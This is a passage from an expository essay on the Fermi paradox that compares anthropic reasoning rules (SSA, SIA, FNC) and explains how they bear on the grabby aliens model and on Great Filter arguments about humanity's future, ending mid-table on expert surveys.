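Red dwarf stars offer a different kind of test, because they can last a trillion years and the chance of completing n hard steps in time T grows as T<sup>n</sup>. If their planets stayed habitable 100 times as long as the Earth, two hard steps would be 10,000 times as likely there, and five would be 10 billion times as likely. Almost all observers should then live around red dwarfs, but we don't. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something, such as stellar flares, makes these planets far less suitable for complex life. If astronomers found that the planets were as habitable as the Earth, believers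 in hard steps would have to explain why we orbit the Sun.

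## Choosing a rule for reasoning from our own existence

Two people can agree on every measurement, start from the same prior and accept the same model of how civilizations spread, but still disagree about whether we are alone because they reason differently from the fact "I exist". On Carter's view, described in the last section, this fact is no evidence of how common life is. Others think it is strong evidence that life is common, because a universe with more observers is more likely to contain any particular one.

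Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The reference class is the group you count yourself among, such as all humans or all members of technological civilizations. Your observations favor hypotheses under which a larger share of that class sees what you see, and a hypothesis doesn't become more likely just because it implies more observers.

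Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you first multiply the prior of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies. People who accept SIA normally apply SSA as well. The reference class then cancels out, because multiplying the number of observers in the class by the share who see what you see gives the number who see what you see.

Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) in 2006 to avoid reference classes. Under FNC, you treat everything you remember as evidence, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how probable it is under each hypothesis that someone with exactly those memories exists. The method is "non-indexical" because you leave out the fact that this person is you. If each of C civilizations has a tiny chance ε of producing such a person, the probability that one exists is about C × ε, so doubling the number of civilizations doubles it.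 FNC therefore gives the same answers as SIA, unless the universe is so large that it probably contains duplicates of you.

### One example under each rule

Suppose the universe is either sparse or crowded, with equal prior probabilities. The crowded universe has 1,000 times as many civilizations, but both certainly contain at least one. Almost every civilization at our stage sees an empty sky in the sparse universe, compared with 10 per cent in the crowded one, where the rest can see signs of their neighbours.

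| Rule | Odds for the crowded universe, counting our existence | Odds after seeing an empty sky | Probability of the crowded universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of all civilizations at our stage | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| SSA, class of those that see an empty sky | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SIA | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| FNC | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Everyone in the table accepts the same observations of the sky and the same account of how civilizations behave, yet one person is 91 per cent sure that the universe is sparse and another is 99 per cent sure that it is crowded.

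SIA doesn't always favour the crowded universe. If only one civilization in a million there saw an empty sky, the odds for the crowded universe under SIA would be 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, or 1,000 to 1 against.

### Doomsday and the reference class

The standard objection to SSA is that it leads to the Doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and credited to Carter. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If there will only ever be 200 billion humans, the chance that a random human has your place in the order is 1,000 times as high as it would be if there were 200 trillion. Under SSA, someone who had given the short future a 1 per cent chance should therefore raise it to 91 per cent, without learning anything about asteroids or wars. SIA cancels this shift exactly, because it also weights each future by the number of people in it, and the long future has 1,000 times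 as many.

Leslie and Carter accept the argument. Neal calls it absurd, mainly because the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who formulated SSA, compares that choice to choosing a prior, which many people do without worrying. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class reflects no factual belief. That seems right, because people can cite chemistry or astronomy when they argue about a prior, but it is hard to see what evidence would settle whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class.

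Neal also tests SSA by imagining companions who share all our data. His example is Marochnik's theory that Earth-like planets can exist only in a narrow region of the Galaxy, which includes the Sun. If that region held 1 per cent of the stars and Earth-like planets were everywhere, we would have had only a 1 per cent chance of finding ourselves there. Under SSA, our location would therefore favour Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1.

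Now suppose that, whichever theory is true, a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star. The beings in the Sun know everything we know. Both theories allow an Earth-like planet here, so its existence gives these beings no reason to favour either theory. Neal compares this to finding a fish in an acidic lake, which does not help to show whether its species lives only in acidic lakes.

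So if we and the star-beings each use our own kind as the reference class, we disagree despite having the same evidence. Using a class that includes both kinds restores agreement, but then the answer depends on how many star-beings there are. With a dozen per star, everyone favours Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1, and with trillions per star the odds are even. It is strange that the number of beings living in stars should affect what anyone concludes about planets.

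### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA has its own standard objection, the Presumptuous Philosopher. In this thought experiment, two cosmological theories are otherwise equally plausible, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA is a trillion times more confident in the first. Almost no experiment could change the philosopher's mind, because the chance of experimental error or fraud is far greater than one in a trillion.

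Neal replies that this story combines two cases. In the first, the theories disagree about how densely observers are spread through a universe of known size. Neal thinks it is correct to prefer more observers here, and the star-beings support him because they reach the same conclusions as SIA by ordinary reasoning. In the second, the theories disagree about the size of the universe. FNC still gives the same trillion-fold preference, but Neal admits that companions don't support it. He thinks this case is unclear because nobody has a sound basis for setting priors on the universe's size or shape. The physicist Ken Olum suggested giving larger universes lower priors in proportion to their size, which Neal finds contrived.

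SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. There are about 10<sup>21</sup> times as many bacteria as humans. Under SSA, if the reference class is all intelligent observers, you should lower the odds that bacteria are intelligent by that factor, because if they were intelligent, you would probably have been a bacterium. Under FNC the odds don't change, because whether bacteria are intelligent doesn't affect whether a human with your memories exists.

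In an infinite universe, someone with your memories is certain to exist under almost any hypothesis, so FNC can't be used to distinguish between hypotheses. Many cosmologists favour theories that imply an infinite universe. Neal recommends ignoring the problem for now, because duplicates of you would become likely only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. This policy is practical, but it leaves FNC without a justification if the universe is infinite.

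One argument for SIA comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, SSA suggests that she should think the probability of heads is a half, while SIA suggests a third. At each waking, she can take a bet that wins her 2 dollars on tails and loses her 3 on heads. If she always accepts, she gains 4 dollars in total on tails and loses 3 on heads, so she gains on average. Accepting makes sense if the probability of heads is a third. But it also makes sense if she keeps the probability at a half and takes into account that she will bet twice on tails, so the bet does not settle what she should believe.

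Anthropic decision theory applies the same idea to larger questions. You consider how many copies of you are making the same choice under each hypothesis, instead of changing your probabilities.

### The density that SIA favours

Applied to the Fermi observation, SIA gives surprisingly definite numbers, because our existence and the empty sky pull in opposite directions. Neal writes the probability that someone with your memories exists as

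p × e<sup>−fpV</sup>.

Here p is the chance that such a person arises if no other species interferes, and it also determines how often other species arise. The factor f measures how likely a species is to interfere, either by settling the Earth or by revealing itself to you. V is the amount of space and time from which a species could have done so. So fpV is the expected number of species that would have interfered by now.

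Increasing p makes your existence more probable until fpV reaches 1, and less probable after that. At the peak, the chance that nobody has interfered is e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37 per cent. Neal concludes that the silence is not surprising. Discovering another species would not be surprising either, especially if we searched somewhat beyond the region from which one would have affected us without any effort on our part.

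This ceiling on p also makes the Presumptuous Philosopher problem less severe. Many separate factors contribute to p, so the preference for more observers is spread across all of them. Neal gives one factor, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, a prior mean of 0.111. FNC raises this mean to 0.137 if there is no possibility of interference, but leaves it at 0.111 if that possibility is large (V = 10 in his units).

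The same ceiling matters for *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, which applies SIA to the idea that life travels between stars. A universe where this happens might contain a billion times as many civilizations, so under SIA we probably live in one, even if life rarely begins. But that many civilizations would also make an empty sky much less likely. SIA favors such a universe by the full factor of a billion only if most of its civilizations never become visible to one another.

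*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) illustrates the two opposing effects with three hypotheses about the observable universe, which has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. If civilizations arise once per 10<sup>10</sup> stars, there should be a trillion of them, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. If they arise once per 10<sup>20</sup> stars, there are about 100, and it is not very surprising that none has come. If they arise once per 10<sup>30</sup> stars, the silence is practically certain, but there are 10<sup>10</sup> times fewer copies of us than under the middle hypothesis. Given the silence, SIA therefore strongly favours the middle hypothesis.

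For the full calculation, Finnveden used a prior similar to Sandberg and colleagues' but far more pessimistic, with a median of one origin of life per 10<sup>100</sup> planets. If probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, civilizations from about 1.74 × 10<sup>16</sup> Earth-like planets could have reached us by now. Updating on the silence and on our existence gave a median chance of 3.9 × 10<sup>−17</sup> that a planet produces an intergalactic civilization. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.68 expected arrivals, which is close to the peak in Neal's formula.

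In Finnveden's simulation, by the time probes from Earth arrive, other civilizations have already taken about 95 per cent of the space the probes could ever reach. If we stayed at home, others would eventually take about two thirds of the remainder. A commenter doubted the exact figures, and Finnveden agreed that the chance per planet depends heavily on travel speed and on how quickly planets form. The share of space others would occupy without us is less sensitive to these assumptions, and Finnveden puts it between 30 and 95 per cent. All of these estimates assume that travel between galaxies is possible.

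### What should be visible under SIA

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) examines whether we should be able to see a civilization that is spreading from galaxy to galaxy. Let K be the expected number of such civilizations that would have reached us by now. With a log-uniform prior, each value of K starts with a weight proportional to 1 ÷ K. SIA multiplies this by K, because more expanding civilizations imply more civilizations like ours. Since none has arrived, we also multiply by the chance of that, which is e<sup>−K</sup>. The resulting weight is proportional to e<sup>−K</sup>, so K has about a 94 per cent chance of lying between 0.01 and 3. This holds however many orders of magnitude the prior covers, provided it extends well beyond that range at both ends.

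Light travels faster than settlers, so we could see some civilizations before they arrive. If settlers move at a fraction v of the speed of light, they have had time to reach us from a share v³ of the places and times whose light has reached us. The expected number of civilizations that are visible but not yet here is then

1 ÷ v³ − 1,

and the chance that at least one is visible is 1 − v³.

| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | Share that would already be here | Expected number visible | Chance that at least one is visible |
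|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 36 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 7 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 0.03 | 3% |

Results this precise are suspicious when they come from so little information. Olson notes that the answer depends on neither the history of planet formation nor the limits of the prior, which suggests that SIA is a very strong assumption. He calls SIA the weakest link in his argument and says he would not be greatly surprised if SSA or some other rule suited cosmology better.

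*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) also treats the expansion speed as unknown. SIA divides the prior for each speed by the cube of that speed, since slow expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Someone who began with even odds on two speeds, a tenth and nine tenths of the speed of light, would become 99.9 per cent sure of the slower one. SIA also lowers the estimated chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand.

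Olson and Ord propose this as a test of SIA. If SIA and their model are right, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to develop tiny spacecraft that travel at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unexpected difficulties. If much faster travel turned out to be practical, something would be wrong with SIA or with their model.

However, the prediction depends on what astronomers have already ruled out. By Olson and Ord's formula, a survey that was certain to notice every visible expanding civilization, and found none, would restore even odds. If the survey had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each one, the 99.9 per cent would fall to 63 per cent. They leave open what share of visible expanding civilizations existing observations should have revealed. If it is half or more, fast spacecraft would be only weak evidence against SIA.

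### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues reason from when we appeared rather than from the number of observers. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents new civilizations like ours from arising there and dies out only if another grabby civilization displaces it. Quiet civilizations do not expand like this and are much harder to see. When two grabby civilizations meet, they stop expanding into each other's space.

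The model has three parameters. The chance that a grabby civilization has begun in a small region by time t after the Big Bang is

(t ÷ k)<sup>n</sup>,

as long as no other grabby civilization has taken the region first. The power n comes from the hard steps discussed earlier, k sets the timescale, and s is the speed of expansion. With n = 6, the chance is 64 times as high after twice as much time.

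Hanson and colleagues estimate n from two gaps in the Earth's history. The gap formula given earlier gives estimates of 3.9 hard steps from the habitable time that remains and 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. They adjust for several complications, such as easy steps that use up time, and choose 6 as a middle value, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale k from when we exist. They assume that humans have some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, and that our place and time are typical of those where grabby civilizations begin. This lets them treat the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from those civilizations' starting dates. They argue that this works even if humans never expand, just as a visitor to a strange planet could judge its gravity from how high a jump would go, without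 jumping.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none of them. In their simulations, these civilizations control between a third and a half of the universe by the time a typical new one begins. If they expanded slowly, we would see many of their territories, usually looking far larger than the full Moon. Fast expansion would explain the empty sky, because most of the civilizations we might have seen would already have reached Earth, and we would never have existed.

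With these estimates, each grabby civilization eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the assumed density of galaxies, neighbouring civilizations are roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. If our descendants expand, they would meet another grabby civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. For n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimates of the time until that meeting runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. For n = 12 and three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

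We can infer less from the model about quiet civilizations, because nobody knows how many of them exist for every grabby one. With n = 6 and expansion near the speed of light, the ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations would have to exceed 10,000 for us to expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our Galaxy. For us to expect one to be active here now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million, assuming that each lasts a million years. SIA favours higher ratios in direct proportion to their size.

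Ivliev questions whether the expansion would be visible. If machines spread quietly, seeing no frontier is only weak evidence that nothing is expanding towards us. Hanson and colleagues similarly consider that grabby civilizations might change their territory in ways too subtle for us to have noticed. We could then infer nothing about their speed from the empty sky, but astronomers could look for faint circular borders. The rest of the model would still apply, provided we could tell that we are not inside such a territory.

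### Whether we are early

The main argument for grabby aliens is that humans seem to have appeared very early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. If their planets stay habitable, most civilizations should arise in the far future, because hard steps favour long-lived planets. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, we are among the first 1 per cent of civilizations for any power above 1.5. Grabby civilizations would explain why we appeared so early, because once they have filled the universe, no other civilization can arise in empty space.

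If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, the same calculation still puts us in roughly the first 11 per cent when n = 6, but a one-in-ten coincidence hardly needs aliens to explain it. The puzzle therefore depends mostly on whether planets around red dwarfs are habitable. Besides being exposed to the flares, these planets may have lost their atmospheres or have one side always facing the star.

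Hanson and colleagues reply that showing red dwarfs to be less suitable isn't enough, and one would have to rule them out almost entirely. They also think the case against red dwarfs assumes that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of these problems. This is a fair reason not to rule out red dwarfs, but it isn't evidence that complex life can evolve around them.

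Some invented numbers show how much this matters under SSA. Suppose the prior chance that grabby civilizations impose a deadline is 50 per cent. Suppose also that a date as early as ours has a 1 per cent chance if red dwarf planets are habitable and there is no deadline, and a 50 per cent chance otherwise. Our date then raises the probability of a deadline to 98 per cent if red dwarf planets are certainly habitable, but only to 66 per cent if there is an even chance that they are. If they are certainly uninhabitable, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

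Cook's fuller version of this comparison, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, has eight uncertain parameters, including the longest time a planet can stay habitable. Cook used SSA with the reference class that Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, which contains only civilizations that are not yet grabby, but could not reproduce their conclusion. Our early arrival is mostly evidence against long-lived habitable planets in this model, which gives a probability of about 85 per cent that we will never meet grabby civilizations. The conclusion would reverse if we were certain that long-lived planets could support advanced life. Cook also suspects that Hanson and colleagues' paper contains an error.

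In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson raises a different problem with the reference class. Grabby civilizations would probably contain trillions of times as many experiences as civilizations like ours. If the class includes their members, we are extremely unusual even if the model is right. According to Aaronson, Hanson accepts that our experience is of the human kind and tries to account for our other observations from there. That is a legitimate starting point, but anyone who leaves most future observers out of the class because we aren't among them could also leave out civilizations around red dwarfs for the same reason, and then we would not be early.

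Our early date is not a puzzle under SIA or FNC. With either rule, we count the observers who live where and when we do, and civilizations that arise trillions of years later do not change that number. Someone who uses either rule may still believe in grabby aliens, but not because humans appeared early.

### Which results depend on the rule

Cook applied several rules to the same model and the same three priors, taking into account that we see no grabby civilizations. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe. The two rows on anthropic decision theory instead give how far someone should act as if we are alone.

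| Rule | Optimistic prior | Middle prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| SSA, only civilizations that are not grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Anthropic decision theory, valuing total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic decision theory, valuing average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |

In this model, changing the reference class moves the answer by only a few percentage points, and changing the prior moves the SSA figures by less than 30 points. Switching from SSA to SIA changes the answer from "we are probably alone" to "we are almost certainly not alone." The decision theory gives either result, depending on whether a person cares about total or average welfare.

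The choice of rule also affects what we can infer about expansion speed from an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues take it as evidence for fast expansion. Under SIA, a complete search that found nothing would only undo the earlier shift towards slow expansion.

All the rules make it less likely that expanding civilizations are very common. Under SIA, the chance that none would have reached us becomes too small. Under SSA, nearly every civilization like ours would have arisen earlier, before others took the available space. But only SIA and FNC also make it much less likely that expanding civilizations are extremely rare. Under Olson's version of SIA, the chance that K is below one in a million is one in a million, whereas SSA keeps most of the prior probability of such low values.

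The geometry of expansion doesn't depend on the counting rule either, so under any of the rules we should expect to rarely see a civilization coming if it spreads at nearly the speed of light.

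## Drawing conclusions about humanity's future

The best-known conclusion drawn from the silence is a warning about our future. It rests on the idea of the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilization visible across space. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) listed nine steps on that path: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosive spread through space. Given the usual expectations about technology, he thought our descendants had more than a one in a thousand chance of taking the last step within a million years.

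The chance that a star produces an expanding civilization is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. The visible universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars and apparently no such civilization, so the product can't be much more than 10<sup>−22</sup>. Hanson reached that figure with eleven steps: about nine improbable biological ones, getting the right planet, and surviving the near future. If each step has a one-in-a-hundred chance on average, the product is 10<sup>−22</sup>.

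Because the limit applies to the whole product, anyone who raises the estimate for one step may have to lower it for another. If the steps up to our stage were easy, the steps after it must be very hard. Even if life began only once per galaxy, that would account for about half of the 22 orders of magnitude, and something else would have to account for the rest. In a later post, *Beware future filters*, Hanson calculated that if 10 per cent of the filter on a logarithmic scale is still ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonization is below 1 per cent. Ten per cent of 22 orders of magnitude is 2.2, or a chance of about 0.6 per cent.

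A civilization can fail to expand without dying out. Hanson noted that if interstellar travel is effectively impossible, we might survive for a long time without leaving the Solar System. He also thought most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he believed we understand least.

### Why life on Mars might be bad news

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hoped that space probes would find Mars completely sterile. If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the Galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. Finding simple microbes would still leave many later steps as candidates. Bostrom said that finding a fossil vertebrate would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover", because it would eliminate most of those steps.

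A filter in our future would also have to pass the reliability test. A collapse that delays a species by a thousand years would make no difference, since species on older planets would have had time to recover repeatedly. Bostrom thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly all advanced civilizations discover and that nearly always destroys them.

A simple model shows how evidence about the early steps affects the later ones. Suppose there may be a barrier before our stage, after it, or both, and that either barrier would be enough to explain the silence. Let e be the probability of an early barrier and x the probability of a late one, both judged without considering the silence. If the two are independent, the silence rules out only the case with no barrier, and the probability of a late barrier becomes

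x ÷ (e + x − ex).

The table uses a value of 10 per cent for x.

| Early barrier, before considering the silence | Late barrier, after considering it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |

If a discovery on Mars lowered the probability of an early barrier from 50 to 10 per cent, the probability of a late barrier would rise from 18 to 53 per cent. So Bostrom's reasoning works in this model. But the silence alone can multiply the probability of a late barrier by at most 1 ÷ e, where e is the probability of an early barrier. For someone who thinks an early barrier is as likely as not, the silence can at most double the probability of a late one.

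In *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020) apply similar reasoning to planets around other stars. They imagine a space telescope that examines about 60 rocky planets at suitable distances from their stars. If all 60 had life and a second search found no technology on any of them, we could be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of inhabited planets have detectable technology. The filter would then probably lie in our recent past or near future. If neither search found anything, they calculate that the limit would be 64 per cent, assuming that about three of the planets had undetected life. If none had life, we would learn nothing about inhabited planets from the search for technology.

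Haqq-Misra and colleagues disagree with Hanson about what finding alien technology would mean. He considered radio signals from aliens bad news, because they would show that reaching our stage is easy. Haqq-Misra's group would celebrate discovering many planets with lasting, energy-intensive technology, because it would show that civilizations can survive the stage we are in. Both views are reasonable, because they concern different discoveries. Signals from species no more advanced than we are would not show that anyone survives for long. Old technological civilizations would make survival look likely, but we would still have to explain why none of them had filled the Galaxy.

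### Which estimates the silence lowers

Sandberg and colleagues reply that the silence mainly lowers our estimates of the most uncertain factors, and that these factors describe steps in our past. They calculated how each version of the Fermi observation changes the median of f<sub>l</sub>, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and of L, the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

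| What the update assumes | Median f<sub>l</sub> | Median L |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the prior) | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilization around 1,000 sampled stars | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| No civilization within 18 parsecs | 3.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 900,000 years |
| No settlers have ever stayed in our part of the Galaxy | 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup> | 1 million years |

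When the silence is taken into account, the median estimate of the fraction of suitable planets where life begins (f<sub>l</sub>) falls by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median estimate of how long civilizations remain detectable (L) falls by a factor of about 2 at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. In about half the cases in their prior, life begins on practically no planets. In those cases we would expect silence however long civilizations last, so it gives no reason to think their lifetimes are short.

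The factor of 10<sup>37</sup> makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the size of the fall in the median depends mostly on how wide the prior was. The prior already gave a probability of about 23 per cent that f<sub>l</sub> is below 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, and the settlement update raises this to 50 per cent. A rough recalculation suggests that if the prior's standard deviation were 22 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the same update would lower the median by a factor of about 10<sup>20</sup>.

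More seriously, the settlement update could not have lowered L, because its formula uses N ÷ L, the rate at which civilizations arise, and L cancels out. The model also has no separate factor for the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to settle other stars, which is the step that worried Hanson. The closest factor is f<sub>c</sub>, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, but its prior excludes values below 0.01.

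Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if researchers reduce the uncertainty about the past factors to less than 7 orders of magnitude, or if f<sub>c</sub> turns out to be radically uncertain. Nobody is close to meeting the first condition, because there is still no good lower limit on how often life begins. The second is easier to meet. Sandberg and colleagues took their range for f<sub>c</sub> from published estimates and admit that they found no clear arguments for it. If f<sub>c</sub> has to include the chance of expanding through space, it is hard to justify any lower limit for it.

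Even then, their prior would not support a strong warning. It gives roughly even odds that life is extremely rare, so by the formula above the silence could about double the probability of a late barrier, for example from 10 to 18 per cent.

### When a discovery would be good news

Verendel and Häggström tested Bostrom's argument with the three-step model described earlier. Let r be the chance that a suitable planet develops primitive life, s the chance that such life leads to a civilization like ours, and q the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across the observable universe. They treat each of N planets as an independent trial that succeeds with probability rsq. The likelihood of the silence is then

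(1 − rsq)<sup>N</sup>.

Finding primitive life on one planet multiplies this likelihood by r, and finding a civilization at our stage multiplies it by rs. They use the expected value of q to measure humanity's prospects. Like Bostrom, they don't count our own existence as evidence about r and s, though they accept that this is disputed.

They tried three priors. The first makes r, s and q independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They doubt that this is reasonable, because it gives a probability of only 10<sup>−50</sup> that r is below 10<sup>−50</sup>, and r might be that small if the origin of life needs the chance assembly of one particular long RNA molecule. The second prior makes the three probabilities independent and log-uniform from 10<sup>−100</sup> to 1. The third has the same range but makes all three equal. The table gives the expected value of q when their formulas are applied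 to 10<sup>22</sup> planets.

| Prior | Before any evidence | After the silence | After also finding primitive life | After also finding a civilization at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 50% | 3.8% | 2.0% | About 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Log-uniform, independent | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% | About 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Log-uniform, all equal | 0.43% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 29 million |

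With either independent prior, finding a civilization like ours would be far worse news than finding primitive life. With the third prior, finding primitive life would raise the expected value of q more than a hundredfold. The silence makes it unlikely that the shared probability is much above 1 in 20 million, and finding a planet with life would suggest that it is not far below that.

The discovery raises our estimate of q under the third prior but still leaves it extremely low. Humanity's chance is then 1 in 43 million, compared with 2 per cent under the first prior.

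Even if someone only divides their belief between the second and third priors, the same calculation shows that finding primitive life is good news if the third gets at least about a fifth of the weight. The discovery would be so improbable under the third prior that it would nearly rule that prior out, along with its tiny values of q. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on being fairly confident that the difficulty of the early steps is unrelated to that of the later ones.

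### Grace's argument from our own existence

Verendel and Häggström did not count our existence as evidence, but anyone who accepts SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers like us, has to. Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that counting it puts the filter in our future. If the early steps are easy, more civilizations reach our stage, so SIA favours easy early steps. There must still be a large filter somewhere to explain why we see no other civilizations, so the later steps must be hard.

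Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, gives a simple version of the doomsday argument. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization like ours, multiplied by the chance that such a civilization expands, is 10<sup>−10</sup>, and the first chance has a log-uniform prior from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 1. SIA gives more weight to values that imply more civilizations like ours, so it raises the probability that the first chance is between 0.1 and 1 from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. If the first chance is in that range, a civilization at our stage has at most a one in a billion chance of expanding.

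Such a large shift can outweigh strong initial doubts. Grace considered someone who gives a one in a billion chance that half the filter is ahead, and otherwise expects at most one order of magnitude of it to be ahead. If the whole filter is 22 orders of magnitude, there would be at least 10 billion times as many civilizations at our stage in the first case as in the second. Under SIA, this person should then be about 91 per cent sure that half the filter is ahead.

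SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday argument. It doesn't cancel Grace's version, because we don't know how many civilizations have reached our stage. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), she found that FNC also reliably raises the estimated risk of extinction, while the result under SSA can depend on the reference class. Hanson wrote in *Very Bad News* that Grace's argument had drastically increased his estimate of the risk.

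Stuart Armstrong objected in *SIA won't doom you* that the result depends on the prior. He imagined four equally probable worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. SIA doubles the weight of the more populous world in both pairs, so the probability of a late filter stays at one half. One commenter replied that SIA does favour a late filter if all the worlds have the same number of planets. This seems right for the observable universe, where we have a rough idea of how many planets there are.

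Armstrong's other objection, about timing, is harder to answer. SIA favours many civilizations at our stage now, but this implies a late filter only if many also reached it long ago. If life everywhere needed billions of years and is reaching our stage only now, many civilizations could exist with no filter ahead of them. Armstrong thought such a world very unlikely, but SIA would raise its probability too. He expected a fuller analysis to still show a slightly higher risk of doom.

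Xu, who wrote his post after interviewing Carl Shulman, has a more fundamental objection. If some civilizations expand, they might run computer simulations containing vast numbers of people who seem to be in our position. If those simulations contained a trillion times as many such people as live in all the unsimulated civilizations of a world with a late filter, SIA would favour expansion by a trillion to one. Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk also stops implying doom under SIA once it includes simulations. This is not very reassuring, because whoever runs a simulation could switch it off before its inhabitants expand into space. Xu does not endorse SIA, and his argument shows that SIA's predictions depend heavily on which observers we include.

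Grace's argument also does not apply equally to every danger. Bostrom lists a superintelligent AI with destructive goals among possible catastrophes. But the forum wiki entry *Great Filter* credits Grace with pointing out that such an AI could not be the filter if it expanded through space, because it would be as visible as its makers would have been. Such an AI could still destroy us, but the silence gives us no reason to think it will.

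### Warnings and reassurances

Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes that falling birth rates are the filter that explains why we see no other civilizations. His model projects that the human population will peak later this century and approach extinction some time after 2500, and he sees no reason why other civilizations would escape the same decline. He also suggests that machines will never become conscious, because otherwise we would see conscious machines colonizing the universe. Both inferences assume that many civilizations have already reached our stage. If hardly any have, there would be no alien machines to see, even if machines can be conscious.

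Rahvar and Rouhani are more careful about the same assumption. Their 5,000-year limit on the average lifetime of civilizations applies only if every Earth-like planet produces a civilization. If one planet in a thousand does, the same formula gives a limit of 5 million years. They describe their result as a constraint and not a prediction.

The table lists what each of the main conclusions needs.

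| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The silence is a strong warning | The steps up to our stage are very probably easy |
| Life on Mars would be bad news | It had a separate origin, and the difficulty of early steps is mostly unrelated to that of later ones |
| The silence is little evidence about our survival | We are much more uncertain about the early steps than about the later ones, including expansion |
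| Our existence puts the filter ahead | SIA is correct, many civilizations reached our stage long ago, and simulations don't outnumber them |

The third conclusion is not a reassurance. Sandberg warns in his FAQ that a filter in the past does not imply that we are safe. A danger that destroys half of all civilizations accounts for only 0.3 of the 22 orders of magnitude in Hanson's filter, and one that destroys 99 per cent accounts for two. An early filter could easily account for the rest, so the sky would look the same whether nuclear war had a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of ending our civilization.

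## Judging the reasoning when the answer is unknown

If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a few hundred days, anyone can later check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of them. We can't do the same for an estimate of the chance that we are alone, because there is only one Galaxy and it may take centuries to find out what it contains. People have instead tried to judge the reasoning by polling experts, making forecasts and bets, saying in advance what a search would show, and testing arguments for consistency.

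### What experts believe

Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues emailed scientists between February and June 2024, asking them to rate statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Between 37 and 45 per cent replied (*Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, 2025).

| It is likely that the universe contains… | Who answered | Agree |
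|---|---|---|
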